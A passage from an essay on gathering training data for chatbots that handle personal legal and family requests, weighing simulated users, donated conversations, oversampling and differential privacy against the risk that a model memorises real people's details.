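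A model could also play the client. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes models trained on WildChat conversations to write the user's side of a chat from a summary of what the user wants. A developer could give such a model summaries of invented legal problems and produce many conversations cheaply. But many names have already been removed from WildChat, and a model trained on an unfiltered log without differential privacy might repeat real ones. Bean and colleagues found that simulated users poorly predicted how well real people would do with a chatbot.

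### Conversations that people donate

Donated conversations are real and can be numerous. Donors in Zaman and Hoque's study provided nearly 38,000 conversations containing health information, almost three times the number of prompts in InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning. They should also be less guarded than conversations on a site like WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. However, the donors gave their conversations for research, so a developer would need separate permission to train on them.

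As with medical records, the people who agree to share their conversations may not be typical, and they presumably hold back the most embarrassing ones. A developer could partly correct for this by requesting and paying for particular kinds of conversation, such as those about disputes with landlords.

Interpersonal requests are the hardest to donate properly. Dana can consent to the use of her own story, but not on behalf of Kevin or their mother. The developer would still have to replace or remove their details, and even then Kevin would recognise the quarrel. Consent also doesn't stop a model from memorising its training data, so donors would be accepting a risk they can't easily judge.

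### Repeating the rare cases

If some personal requests survive the filter, a developer can show them to the model more often. Apart from the overfitting described earlier, this creates a privacy risk, because repetition makes a model memorise. In Yu and colleagues' test with ordinary training, the model reproduced the fake phone numbers and addresses that appeared ten times, but not those that appeared once. Repeating the most personal prompts would leave the people in them most exposed.

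Differential privacy doesn't remove this conflict. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that oversampling can't be combined directly with private training, because the guarantee depends on each example counting once. If a prompt appears twice, an ε of 5.98 becomes 11.96, and the worst-case ratio rises from about 395 to about 156,000.

A developer can safely oversample the invented prompts instead, because Yu and colleagues' generator can write any number of them without further privacy loss. The developer could generate ten million and keep every one about guardianship. But if the generator learned only that people ask what guardianship means, the developer would get thousands of versions of that question and few requests for help writing a letter to a brother.

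The noisy counts may be more useful for deciding what else to collect. A developer could draw up its own list of request types, such as letters to relatives and replies to court petitions, and privately count how many real prompts match each one. It could then ask lawyers to write cases, or users to donate them, wherever the training data fell well short of the count. The count would reveal very little about Dana, and the cases wouldn't depend on what a generator had learned from her prompt.
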